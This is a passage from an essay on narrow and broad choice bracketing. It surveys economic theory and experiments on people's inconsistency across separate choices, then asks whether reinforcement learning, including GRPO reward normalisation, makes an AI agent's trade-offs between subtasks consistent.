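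A trader can also profit from different prices by selling a narrow bracketer a bundle in the choice where the bracketer pays more and buying it back in the choice where the bracketer accepts less. A later version of Fallucchi and Kaufmann's paper, *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, shows that an observer can distinguish narrow from broad bracketing if and only if the person will pay more for some bundle in one choice than in another.

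With the even split, for example, extra compute is worth about 0.07 per unit in the search and 0.14 in the analysis. A trader could buy a little from the search at 0.08 and sell it to the analysis at 0.13. The agent would have a better allocation, but it would have paid the trader 0.05 per unit for a transfer it could have made itself for free.

### When narrow and broad choices always agree

A narrow and a broad bracketer may happen to make the same choices from a particular pair of menus. Fallucchi and Kaufmann worked out which preferences make them agree on every pair. They assume that some good, such as money, can measure the value of everything else, and they write M(X) for the most the agent would pay for X. Under continuity conditions that they do not fully specify, narrow and broad choices always coincide if and only if

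M(X + Y) = M(X) + M(Y) for all X and Y.

The agent's preferences must also not depend on which other options are on the menu.

Suppose an agent would pay $5 for a dataset alone, $5 for the only software that can read it, and $20 for both. If each costs $6, a narrow bracketer, which considers each purchase separately, declines both. A broad bracketer, which considers them together, buys both for $12 and comes out $8 ahead. When the goods are substitutes, a narrow bracketer can buy too much instead. If two similar datasets are worth $10 each but only $12 together, and each costs $9, it buys both and pays $18 for something worth $12. Any difference between the value of two goods together and the sum of their separate values allows a pair of offers like these.

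This condition is much stronger than additive separability. With several goods it requires linear utility, so the tenth unit of a good must be worth as much as the first. The research agent's utility is not linear in x or y, yet it lost nothing by deciding separately at the right price. It escaped because each subtask yielded a different good. Fallucchi and Kaufmann describe a similar case, in which one choice involves work and money and the other involves food and money. There, utility must be linear only in money, the good that both choices share, and can have any shape in work and in food as long as it is separable. With compute in the place of money, the research agent's utility at a fixed price has this form:

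√x + 2√y − p(x + y)

The result changes if both subtasks produce the same good. Suppose both search the same literature, and their combined value is the square root of the total compute they use. At a price of 0.1 per unit, the best total is 25 units. Two narrow bracketers would use 25 units each, because each would treat its own units as the first ones, which have the highest returns.

### Two gambles

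Risk can connect subtasks that share no resource, because an agent may care about the total outcome. For gambles over money, Fallucchi and Kaufmann's condition leads to constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. An agent with CARA preferences gives up the same amount to avoid a given risk however much money it has. If it is risk-averse, its utility from wealth w is −e^(−aw), where a larger a means more caution. For two independent gambles G and H,

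E[e^(−a(w + G + H))] = e^(−aw) · E[e^(−aG)] · E[e^(−aH)]

where E stands for the average weighted by probability. The agent wants this product to be as small as possible. Each gamble affects only its own factor, so the agent can choose the best option in each case while ignoring the other.

At any level of wealth, a CARA agent with a = 0.002 values a gamble with equal chances of winning $150 and losing $100 at $9.54, and two independent such gambles at $19.07. It accepts both gambles, which is the right choice by its own preferences.

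An agent with logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, becomes less cautious as it gets richer. If it has $320, taking one of these gambles is as good as having $321.56 for certain, so a narrow bracketer accepts each of them. But taking both is only as good as having $317.68 for certain. The agent would have done best to accept only one, and even refusing both would have been better than accepting both.

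The same agent can also choose something worse on every reasonable view of risk. Suppose it faces these choices in two subtasks, with a separate coin for each:

- Subtask A: lose $15 for certain, or flip a coin to win or lose $100.
- Subtask B: gain $189 for certain, or flip a coin to gain $100 or $300.

When the agent considers each choice alone, the coin flip in A is as bad as losing $16.03, so it accepts the $15 loss. The flip in B is as good as gaining $190.29, so the agent takes it. Together, these choices give it equal chances of gaining $85 and $285, while the opposite choices would give it equal chances of gaining $89 and $289. The two flips carry the same risk, $100 either side of the average, but the agent gives up $15 to avoid it in A and refuses to give up $11 to avoid it in B. As with the two modules, it pays the higher price and refuses the lower one, although here it uses a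 single utility function throughout.

Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, prove that such a pair exists for any narrow bracketer whose risk premium changes when every payoff in a gamble rises or falls by the same amount. (The risk premium is a gamble's average payoff minus the sure amount the agent considers equally good, here $16.03 for the flip in A and $9.71 for the flip in B.) Their proof assumes that the agent can rank all gambles, always prefers more money, and has, for each gamble, a sure amount it considers equally good. Among expected-utility maximisers, only those with CARA preferences, including risk-neutral ones, are safe from such pairs. Even a very slight tendency to bracket narrowly exposes the others. The paper does not estimate how often such pairs arise outside constructed examples.

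CARA protects a narrow bracketer only when the gambles are independent. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021) omit this condition when stating their proposition. Suppose one subtask offers a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and another offers the reverse bet on the same coin. The agent can pay $5 to avoid either bet. With a = 0.002, it considers each bet alone as bad as losing $9.93, so it pays $5 twice, even though the bets would have cancelled out if it had accepted both. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that when gambles can be correlated, only a risk-neutral narrow bracketer is safe, which follows from Bruno de Finetti's theorem on Dutch books.

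The agent might still have paid the $10 if it had planned jointly. Zhang (2021), in *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk*, distinguishes narrow bracketing from correlation neglect. An agent that neglects correlation considers all its choices together but treats related risks as independent. It would also pay $5 twice here, because it would not realise that the bets cancel out. A planner that handles all of a run's subtasks could make the same mistake if it did not notice that two of them relied on the same web service.

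### An agent with limited computation

Considering every combination of options can take far too long. With thirty subtasks and two options in each, there are more than a billion combinations, but an agent that considers each subtask alone has only sixty options to evaluate. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks when an agent with limited time can maximise expected utility exactly. He defines three properties of an agent's choices:

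- They are rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function.
- They are strongly tractable if an algorithm can make them in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of the options.
- They are symmetric if swapping the labels on the separate decisions makes no difference, as for an investor who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from.

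His first theorem is that if an agent's choices have all three properties, and P ≠ NP, then they reveal an additively separable utility function. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. The theorem also assumes that the agent may face any choice between two lotteries and any set of menus from which it can choose independently. On such menus, the agent behaves exactly as if it bracketed narrowly and made the best choice in each bracket. Conversely, if a utility function is additively separable and quick to compute, an agent can maximise it on these menus in polynomial time.

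Camara illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each piece, the agent chooses whether to receive it on heads or on tails, and the same coin flip applies to every piece. With two pieces, it should choose heads for one and tails for the other, which guarantees it something to eat. A narrow bracketer, which makes each choice separately, is indifferent between heads and tails. It may pick heads for both pieces and then get nothing half the time.

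With two pieces the answer is obvious, but Camara shows that similar problems can be very hard. In a harder version, each piece of fruit becomes a variable that the agent sets to true or false, and the coin becomes a random draw from a long list of conditions such as "variable 1 is true or variable 2 is false". The agent gets its payoff if its settings satisfy the condition drawn, so it does best by satisfying as many conditions as possible. This is the MAX 2-SAT problem, which no algorithm solves in polynomial time unless P = NP. Camara proves that every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable leads to a problem of this kind.

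So an agent that cares only about its total income must be risk-neutral for its choices to be both rational and tractable. This is consistent with the CARA example, where a risk-averse agent's choices were easy, because the gambles in that example were independent and Camara's theorem also covers menus with correlated gambles.

Symmetry is rarely realistic for subtasks, since a test suite and a manual are not interchangeable. Camara finds that without symmetry, rational and tractable choices can follow a more flexible pattern, which he calls dynamic choice bracketing. In his example, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. She can work out separately what to buy in each possible location and then choose where to live. A coding agent could do the same by making a plan for each database it might use and then picking the database.

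In *Tractable Choice*, Camara represents the dependence between decisions as a network, linking two decisions if the utility function cannot be split into a part that ignores one and a part that ignores the other. Under a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, exact maximisation is tractable only if the network's Hadwiger number, a measure of how densely connected it is, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. This condition allows many subtasks to depend on a few shared decisions, but not all of them to depend on each other.

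These theorems concern how worst-case computing time grows as menus get longer, so they do not predict that an agent with a dozen subtasks will bracket narrowly. They have no implications for any single menu, because an algorithm could store the right answer to it. One might object that an agent could use a fast method that finds the best choice 99% of the time and settle for something worse in the remaining 1%. Camara replies that this may be perfectly sensible, but that the agent would not be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which requires the best choice every time.

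He uses this reply to argue against the requirement itself. Some objectives are too hard for an agent to maximise exactly in the time available. For many of these, if another conjecture about computation holds, no tractable method whose choices fit a utility function can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff. Other tractable methods can guarantee at least half, including some greedy algorithms, which build up a solution step by step, but no utility function fits these methods' choices exactly. In the fruit example, a greedy agent could pick heads for one piece and then tails for the next, because it already has something to eat if the coin lands heads.

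An agent with limited computation may do better by its own standards when its choices fit no utility function, contrary to an assumption of the coherence argument. Bales had listed computational demands as one reason to doubt that capable agents would become fully coherent. Camara's result strengthens this point because, for some objectives, an agent can fit the axioms only by giving up any guarantee of a reasonable result.

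### Testing a record of choices for separability

Computation also limits what an observer can find out. In Echenique (2014), in *Testing for Separability Is Hard*, the observer has a record of what a consumer bought at various prices and wants to know whether separable preferences could explain it. Separability here has a weaker meaning than additive separability. The goods fall into two groups, z and o, and the consumer's utility has the form

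v(u(z), o)

This means the consumer ranks bundles of the z goods in the same way no matter how much it has of each o good. Echenique proves that deciding whether a record fits this form is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can settle every case unless P = NP. The problem is NP-complete even with nine goods, so the difficulty comes from the length of the record.

The proof uses pairs of z bundles that the record does not rank directly. The observer can assume the consumer ranks a pair either way, but must then keep that ranking wherever the pair appears. With many such pairs, finding rankings that fit the whole record is like finding true or false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

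Similarly, a developer might want to use a log of an agent's choices to find out whether its priorities in one subtask depend on what happens in the others. If P ≠ NP, no practical test can answer this question for every large log. But Echenique's result applies to records of choices that the observer can't control. A developer who controls the choices can offer the agent the same two options in one subtask while varying the rest of the job. If the agent's strict preference between them reverses, its preferences are not separable, though no number of trials without a reversal would prove that its preferences are separable.

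A developer can also test how an agent brackets by varying the options it is given. One test divides the same possible totals differently between two subtasks, which should not affect the total a broad bracketer chooses. Another changes the options in only one subtask, which should not affect a narrow bracketer's choice in the other. The developer doesn't need to know the agent's utility function for either test, but both are informative only if the agent's preferences would lead to different choices under narrow and broad bracketing. Ellis and Freeman used both tests with people.

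## How consistent are people across separate accounts and choices?

In most experiments, people are not very consistent across separate choices, even when they only need to do simple addition. But the share who choose inconsistently varies widely with the task, and economists disagree about how much of this inconsistency remains after practice.

### Money with labels

Richard Thaler's 1985 theory of mental accounting is mainly about money. Standard economics treats money as fungible, so a dollar is worth the same to its owner whatever its source or label. According to Thaler, people assign money to accounts such as groceries or holidays, and judge a purchase by its effect on its own account. They see each outcome as a gain or a loss in that account, and a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size. How often they total an account also matters, because a morning's loss can leave them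 behind for the day but still ahead for the year.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known illustration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 183 people to imagine arriving at a theatre to buy a $10 ticket and finding that they had lost a $10 note, and 88% said they would still buy the ticket. Another 200 people imagined that they had already bought the ticket and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another. Either way, the person is $10 poorer and has no ticket. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people charge a second ticket to the same mental account as the first, so the play now seems to cost $20, but don't charge the lost note to any particular account.

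The questions were hypothetical, and each person answered only one. But if the two groups were alike, at least 42% of people would pay after losing the note and refuse after losing the ticket. Researchers have since given language models the same test.

In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice* (2013), Hastings and Shapiro studied real petrol purchases. American petrol stations sell several grades, whose prices tend to rise and fall together, so the price gap between premium and regular stays about the same. Suppose a household buys 1,000 gallons a year and every grade goes up by $1 a gallon. The household is $1,000 poorer, and it should be no more likely to switch to regular than if it had lost $1,000 some other way. Hastings and Shapiro found that households were much more likely to switch when petrol prices rose. In late 2008, households moved towards premium as petrol prices collapsed, even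 though a recession was cutting incomes. A model in which each household keeps a petrol budget fit the data well, although models based on loss aversion and on what catches a buyer's attention also explained some of the pattern.

People may also treat money from an experiment as separate from their own. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, asked participants to divide cash between earlier and later payments. Anyone who can borrow at a lower interest rate than the experiment pays for waiting should take the later payment, however impatient they are, and borrow if they need money sooner. Choices made this way would reveal only the market interest rate. The researchers made every payment by instant bank transfer to make this strategy easy and obvious, but participants' choices still did not fit it.

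Ellis and Freeman distinguish mental accounting from narrow bracketing. Someone with mental accounts divides one budget into parts, while a narrow bracketer fails to combine parts that arrive separately. A shopper could keep a strict grocery budget and still correctly add up what she bought in three shops.

### Two gambles at once

Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper also contains the standard demonstration of narrow bracketing. They told people that they faced two decisions at the same time and should look at both before answering:

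- Decision 1: gain $240 for certain, or take a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- Decision 2: lose $750 for certain, or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain of $240 in the first decision and the gamble in the second. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, the risky gain and the sure loss, gives a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. That is $10 better at each probability, so anyone who prefers more money should choose it, whatever they think of risk. When Tversky and Kahneman described the two combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one.

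As in the earlier example with two coin flips, people gave up $10 on average to avoid a risk in the first decision but accepted the same risk in the second, where they could have avoided it for nothing.

The result is weaker when real money is at stake. When Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test with paid choices, 28% of participants chose the dominated pair and 11% chose the pair that dominates it, according to Ellis and Freeman. More of Rabin and Weizsäcker's participants chose the dominated pair when the choices were hypothetical. In a later paid version by Koch and Nafziger, about 32% chose it.

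These percentages are hard to interpret because the design can identify only some narrow bracketers. A person who takes both sure options could be bracketing narrowly or broadly. No pair of choices could count against narrow bracketing, since for any pair, some set of attitudes to risk would make each choice sensible on its own.

### Paying people to do more work

Fallucchi and Kaufmann studied the question using work instead of gambles. They recruited 929 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and 767 finished. Participants decoded sequences of twelve letters into numbers, a task they rated about 7.5 out of 10 for tedium. Each participant stated the lowest extra payment they would accept to decode 15 more sequences, once for each of two different workloads.

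Some participants saw the whole job. They chose, for example, between 15 sequences for $6 in total and 30 sequences for a larger total. Others had the same options in a different form: 15 sequences were compulsory, and they chose between no extra sequences and 15 extra ones. A further group saw this second wording with no compulsory work at all. The average payments they demanded were:

| How the choice was described | First workload | Second workload |
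| --- | --- | --- |
| Total work and total pay | $2.88 | $2.99 |
| Extra work on top of 15 compulsory sequences | $2.07 | $2.70 |
| Extra work, nothing compulsory | $2.31 | $2.74 |

A broad bracketer would give the same answer in the first two rows, because the total work and pay are the same. The answers differed by 81 cents for the first workload and 29 cents for the second, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. A narrow bracketer would give the same answer in the last two rows, because the choice is the same. Those answers differed by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

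The evidence for narrow bracketing is weaker than the evidence against broad bracketing, because failing to find a difference between two rows does not establish that there is none. For the second workload, people with 15 fewer sequences to do overall didn't demand reliably less than those who saw the totals, so how people bracketed could hardly have affected their answers. Fallucchi and Kaufmann also excluded about a quarter of the choices because they were internally inconsistent.

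Still, the result is hard to blame on a lack of mental effort. To bracket broadly, participants had to notice that 15 plus 15 is 30 and add $2 to a payment. Camara's theorem about choices too hard to compute does not apply to a problem this small. A hint also had little effect. When Fallucchi and Kaufmann described the extra sequences as coming after the compulsory ones, which should have reminded people how tired they would be, the average for one workload rose from $2.70 to $2.96, with only marginal evidence of a real change.

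In *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, the later version of the paper, Fallucchi and Kaufmann added an experiment in which they tried to profit from participants who put different prices on the same bundle in different choices. When the price differences came from varying amounts of money, they classified 50.3% of participants as narrow bracketers and 14.6% as broad. But when the differences came from choices that violate expected utility, 13.6% were narrow and 46.3% broad. When they came from people reversing their preference between two options, 26.3% were narrow and 38.1% broad. So narrow bracketing probably isn't a fixed trait that one experiment can measure for all the others.

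### How many people bracket narrowly?

Ellis and Freeman designed their experiments so that a participant could fail both the test for narrow bracketing and the test for broad bracketing. About 100 students took part in each of three versions, and each student made five decisions on paper. Two decisions had two parts, on separate sheets stapled under a cover page that gave the number of parts. The experimenters drew one decision at random and based the payment on the sum of the choices across its parts.

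In the version about risk, participants divided tokens between assets that paid out on different rolls of a die. In one decision, the first part offered ten tokens, each worth $1 if placed on a low roll (1 to 3) or $1.20 if placed on a high roll (4 to 6). The second part offered sixteen tokens, each worth $1 on whichever roll the participant picked. Participants most often put four tokens on low and six on high in the first part, and eight on each in the second, which pays $12 in total on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one.

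The same tokens could have paid $12 on a low roll and $16 on a high roll if a participant had put all ten tokens on high in the first part, then twelve on low and four on high in the second. The common response is worse because it buys $4 of the low-roll payout in the first part, where each dollar costs $1.20 of the high-roll payout, instead of in the second part, where each dollar costs $1. As with the compute in the two-module example, people traded at a worse rate in one place when a better rate was available in another. A cautious person who considered both parts would have arranged to get $14 on any roll, but only one of the 99 participants came close.

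Ellis and Freeman tested for narrow bracketing by repeating some parts in other decisions, where a narrow bracketer should make the same choice again. With one error allowed per participant, such as a single misplaced token, 44 of the 99 participants passed every comparison. People choosing at random would do so about 0.4% of the time. Only 8 of the 99 avoided dominated combinations in both two-part decisions.

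In the second version, participants divided the tokens between two anonymous people. In the part with $16 to divide, narrow bracketers split it almost evenly, at $7.75 and $8.25 on average. Broad bracketers gave $14 to one person and $2 to the other. They had given the second person $12 in the other part, so each recipient ended up with $14 in total.

The third version removed any doubt about preferences by paying participants for the imaginary apples and oranges they bought, using a formula that favoured an even mix. In the first decision, oranges were relatively cheap in one part. The best plan was to buy eight oranges there, and ten apples and two oranges in the other part, which paid $16. Someone who chose the best basket for each part separately would have ended with seven apples and twelve oranges, worth about $14.93.

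Judged on the first part alone, the broad bracketers in this version seemed to lose $1.20 on average, and the narrow bracketers only 22 cents. Over the whole decision, the broad bracketers lost 29 cents and the narrow bracketers $1.41. A reviewer who saw only the first part would have thought the wrong group was careless. A developer who scores each of an agent's subtasks separately could make the same mistake.

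Fewer than half of the participants passed the full test for either kind of bracketing, so Ellis and Freeman also asked which model described each person best. The intermediate model, in which people give some weight to the total and some to each part, fits many more patterns of choice than the other two. Of about 63 million possible patterns in the risk version, 6 fit narrow bracketing exactly, 12 fit broad bracketing and roughly 36,000 fit the main intermediate model. To be fair to the stricter models, they penalised each model for the number of patterns it allowed. This gave the following shares:

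| Version | Narrow | Broad | In between | Unclassified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 78% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Sharing between others | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Shopping | 67% | 27% | 5% | 1% |

With the versions combined, 74% of participants were closest to narrow bracketing, 13% to broad and 6% to something in between. Shopping produced the most broad bracketers, but Ellis and Freeman cannot say why. It may have felt more familiar, it had a correct answer, and it did not require participants to think about risk.

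Ellis and Freeman also tried to get people to bracket broadly. In an online version of the risk experiment with 200 participants, they told some to examine both accounts before buying and showed some both parts on one screen. Neither change had a detectable effect, and only two of the 200 counted as broad bracketers. Of the 102 people who saw the parts in separate tabs, 28 opened both tabs before making their final choices in both two-part decisions. These 28 had all the information they needed to combine the parts, but 21 of them still bracketed narrowly. Because there were hardly any broad bracketers in any group, Ellis and Freeman warn against reading too much into these comparisons, and suspect that stronger prompts might work.

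Their participants faced both parts at once, whereas an agent usually finishes one subtask before starting the next. Sequential choices can go wrong in more ways, because a person may account for what has already happened but ignore the choices still to come, or the reverse. Ellis and Freeman cite experiments by Gneezy and Potters in which people put less into a risky asset when they decided and saw returns each period than when they committed for three periods. They also cite work by Alex Imas, whose participants were more likely to factor an earlier loss into their next decision if the loss was still only on paper. Once they had paid it, they tended to consider the next gamble separately.

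### Values learned in one set of options

A person's preference between two options can also depend on what else is available. In the decoy effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated in 1982, adding an option that few people want changes how they choose between the others. Suppose a buyer is torn between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. A third flat that costs as much as the second but is slightly further from work makes the second more attractive. If the buyer switches from the first flat to the second when the third appears, no single ranking of the flats explains both choices.

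For agents that learn from reward, range adaptation is a closer parallel. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) had 800 people learn by trial and error which of two symbols earned more points. In some pairs, each symbol gave either 10 points or nothing, and in others, either 1 point or nothing. One symbol in each pair gave points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The participants then chose between symbols from different pairs.

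A learner who adapts to the range records each outcome relative to the best and worst outcomes in the same pair:

relative value = (outcome − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

A win therefore counts as 1 whether it brings 10 points or 1, which gives the following averages:

| Symbol | Average points | Average relative value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% chance of 10 points | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 2.5 | 0.25 |
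| 75% chance of 1 point | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 point | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The relative values pick the right symbol in both original pairs. They fail when the choice is between the second and third symbols in the table, because the learner will prefer 0.75 points to 2.5. People tended to make this mistake, and they made it more often when the first stage was easier, for instance when they saw how many points the symbol they rejected would have earned. Better learning within each pair led to worse choices between symbols from different pairs, so good performance on each part can be a poor sign of how well the values will combine.

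In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) gave language models tasks of the same kind. The models saw earlier choices and payoffs as text in the prompt and had to pick the next option. Like people, several models chose well in the original sets of options but made biased choices when the researchers recombined the options. Adding explicit comparisons between outcomes to the prompt improved choices in the original sets and worsened them in the new ones. A simple learning rule that uses relative values described the models' behaviour well.

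The models were not trained further on these payoffs and learned only from the text in their context, so the result is about how a model uses information within a run, not about what reinforcement learning does to its weights. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better on such simple tasks.

### Does practice remove the effect?

Most of these participants were new to the task. Ellis and Freeman gave people few decisions, partly to stop them learning to bracket. Their results therefore don't show how someone would behave after a thousand similar decisions, which is closer to a trained agent's position.

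The longest argument about the effect of practice concerns taxi drivers. Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler (1997) studied drivers in New York, who choose their own hours and earn more per hour on some days than on others. Drivers tended to stop earlier on good days, as if they kept a separate account for each day with its own earnings target. The tendency was weaker among experienced drivers. Stopping at a daily target can reduce a driver's total earnings for the same number of hours. Suppose he can make $20 an hour today and $30 tomorrow. If he stops each day at $240, he works 20 hours in total and earns $480. He would earn $500 by working ten hours each day, or $520 by working eight hours today and twelve tomorrow.

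Henry Farber objected in 2005 that the method could produce this result by itself. The hourly wage was a day's earnings divided by its hours, so overstating a day's hours would also make its wage look low. He instead examined whether drivers stopped working after each trip, and found that their decision depended mainly on hours worked and much less on earnings. Crawford and Meng (2011) reanalyzed Farber's data and argued that a model with targets for both hours and income fit it well.

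Farber returned to the question in 2015 with records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, and few did the opposite to any great extent. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned quickly. These are two of the pressures Grace described, competition and self-correction, and both seem to have affected how drivers handled a fairly simple trade-off they faced every day.

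John List found something similar at markets for sports memorabilia. In a 2003 study, he gave each person one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If people's preferences did not depend on what they owned, about half should have swapped. Just under half of the professional dealers did, compared with fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors. Dealers might already have been different before they gained experience, but List reported in 2011 that people he randomly assigned to gain trading experience also became more willing to swap. Reluctance to part with a possession is a different inconsistency from narrow bracketing, so his results support the general idea that practice helps but do not show that it teaches people to combine their choices.

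I put more weight on Farber's later data than on the original taxi study, because it covers many more trips and the original study had a problem measuring wages. But cab drivers get unusually good feedback.

Drivers see their total takings and hours at the end of each shift, so those who work late on slow nights soon notice how little the extra hours brought in. Households that switch to regular petrol because prices have gone up get no similar feedback to show them their mistake.

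### When separate accounts are sensible

People may have good reason to keep some separate accounts. A person who expects to be tempted can set a limit on eating out and refuse to exceed it, even in a month when she would value another restaurant meal more than the groceries it displaces. Ellis and Freeman mention a model by Simone Galperti in which budgets like this are the best response to present bias, the tendency to overvalue what is immediately available. The budgets limit the effect of the bias and still leave room to adjust when tastes change. The person accepts that her exchange rates differ between accounts because the budgets help her keep to her plans.

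Kőszegi and Matějka (2020), in *Choice Simplification*, derive budgets from limited attention. Their consumer buys many goods while prices and tastes keep changing, and keeping track of each change takes attention. If cinema and theatre are close substitutes, she benefits from noticing which is better this week, because she can easily switch. She gains less from working out each week how much to spend on entertainment overall, since that amount would seldom change by much. She does best to fix an entertainment budget and think only about how to divide it. If the goods are complements, she may instead buy them in a fixed mix without much thought.

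A person's spending can fit no single utility function over goods and still be the best she can do, given the effort that attention takes. But that effort does not explain every inconsistency. In the decoding job, participants had both workloads on the same page and needed only to add them. Temptation is also an unlikely reason for ignoring 15 compulsory sequences.

### From people to trained agents

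People are capable but still inconsistent across separate choices, so a capable agent is not necessarily consistent. But this gives little reason to expect a particular AI agent to be inconsistent, because it might lack whatever causes inconsistency in people.

Of the causes of inconsistency in people, limited attention is the most likely to apply to AI agents. Kőszegi and Matějka's argument applies to anything that must spend resources to use information. An agent uses compute when it reads a long log before each decision, and a copy that handles one subtask may never see the others. Such agents would have reason to work within fixed budgets. In the experiments on people, many participants ignored the other half of the problem even though it was in front of them, so giving an agent the full record of its run might not be enough to make its choices consistent.

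Learning from local feedback could also affect AI agents the way it affects people. Range adaptation can arise in any learner that scores each outcome against the alternatives in the same setting, and language models have shown it in the same kind of task as people. An agent that learned the value of a bug fix in one subtask and of a clear paragraph in another could rank the options correctly within each subtask but have no sound basis for trading a bug fix against a clear paragraph.

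The explanations based on self-control and on feelings about loss need separate evidence. A budget that protects someone from temptation has no purpose for an agent that isn't tempted. A language model might still refuse to replace a lost theatre ticket, because it was trained on writing by people who would refuse. It would give the same answer as those people without the cause Thaler proposed, and it might answer differently in a task that looked less like a human story.

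Agents also differ from people in how they practice. A developer can run the same job thousands of times, reward only the combined result, and discard versions that do badly. This is a much stronger form of the pressure that Farber saw among taxi drivers, but whether it has the same effect depends on what the developer rewards. The drivers learned from their total takings for the day, whereas an agent rewarded separately for each subtask has no such total to learn from.

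## Does training make an agent's trade-offs between tasks consistent?

Reinforcement learning can make an agent's trade-offs consistent, but it directly shapes only the trade-offs that come up during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and the actions that led to more reward become more likely. Developers often apply it to language models after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Whether the resulting agent trades off bugs against compute at the same rate everywhere depends on how the developers divide the work into training episodes and calculate the reward.

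### One return for the whole run

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and its return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The argument for consistency is that when an episode contains several subtasks that all count toward one return, an optimal policy has to trade them off at the rates set by that return.

Suppose the coding agent handles both modules in one episode, gaining 1 point for each bug it fixes and losing 0.1 points for each unit of compute it uses. In either module, a 6-unit fix then has a net gain of 0.4 points, and a 30-unit fix has a net loss of 2. Under the optimal policy, the agent fixes every bug that needs fewer than 10 units and leaves every bug that needs more. The agent's original choices, one 30-unit fix in module A and none of the five 6-unit fixes in module B, total −2 points,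 whereas making only the five fixes in module B would total 2.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves a general version of this. Write Q(s, a) for the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of components,

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

then the expected return is the same weighted sum of the components' expected returns:

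Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

In the example, the weights in both modules are 1 for bugs and −0.1 for compute. The proof uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But every Q on the right-hand side must be computed for the same policy, and some methods for training subtasks separately break this condition.

The argument still works if the agent has a fixed allowance of compute instead of a penalty. Compute used in module A lowers the agent's expected return from module B, so an optimal policy in effect trades off compute against return at the same rate in both modules.

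The argument is about optimal policies, which real training only approximates. Training might leave small differences in how the agent makes trade-offs in different subtasks, because such differences barely reduce performance, as in the earlier example of a research agent.

Discounting can also make the return differ from what the user wants. Many algorithms multiply each reward by a factor γ for every step the agent takes before receiving it. With γ = 0.95, a bug fixed 20 steps later counts for only 0.36 of a bug fixed now. An agent with a fixed compute allowance should spend almost three times as much on a bug in the first module as on an equally important one 20 steps later. These choices fit a single utility function, but one in which a bug's value depends on when the agent fixes it, so a user who cares only about the number of fixed bugs would consider some of the compute wasted.

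The argument also does not cover situations unlike those in training. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives reinforcement learning as a reason to model agents as utility maximisers, because the reward function specifies an explicit objective. He adds in a footnote that trained agents often do not adopt that reward as their utility function, especially in environments that differ from the training one.

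### Tasks trained in separate episodes

A developer might train the agent to fix bugs in some episodes and write manuals in others. The agent then never has to choose between fixing a bug and writing a page of the manual, so its rewards don't determine how many pages a fix is worth.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for fixing a bug and 1 for writing a clear page. One bug is then worth more than five pages. If the developer raises the reward for a page to 10 points, five pages are worth more than one bug. But if the two jobs never occur in the same episode, this change doesn't affect the optimal policy for either, because the policy that produces the most clear pages earns the most points at either rate. Two reward schemes that imply different trade-offs can therefore have the same optimal policies.

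The size of the reward may still affect learning. The agent uses one network for both jobs, and larger rewards usually produce larger updates, so it might become better at manuals and worse at repairs. That would change how well it does each job, which is different from changing how much of one it would give up for the other.

Separate episodes can indirectly set the exchange rate between two jobs if both use the same resource. If the agent learns from its rewards to use up to 10 units of compute on a bug and up to 4 on a page, then a bug is worth two and a half pages. An agent that carried both rates over to a combined job would make consistent choices. But no training episode would have rewarded it for doing so or penalised it for using a different exchange rate, so its choices in its first combined job depend on how its training generalises.

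### Rewards rescaled for each task

Some training methods discard the size of a task's rewards before they update the agent. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common one for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

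adjusted reward = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. With two attempts per task, the calculation looks like this:

| Task | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Adjusted rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a bug | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| Write a manual | 0 and 10 | 5 | 5 | −1 and +1 |

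The developer may have meant a good manual to matter ten times as much as a fix, but the agent does not receive that information. Some versions of the method skip the division, so the updates still differ tenfold in size. But even in those versions, the agent never has to choose between the jobs as long as they stay in separate episodes.

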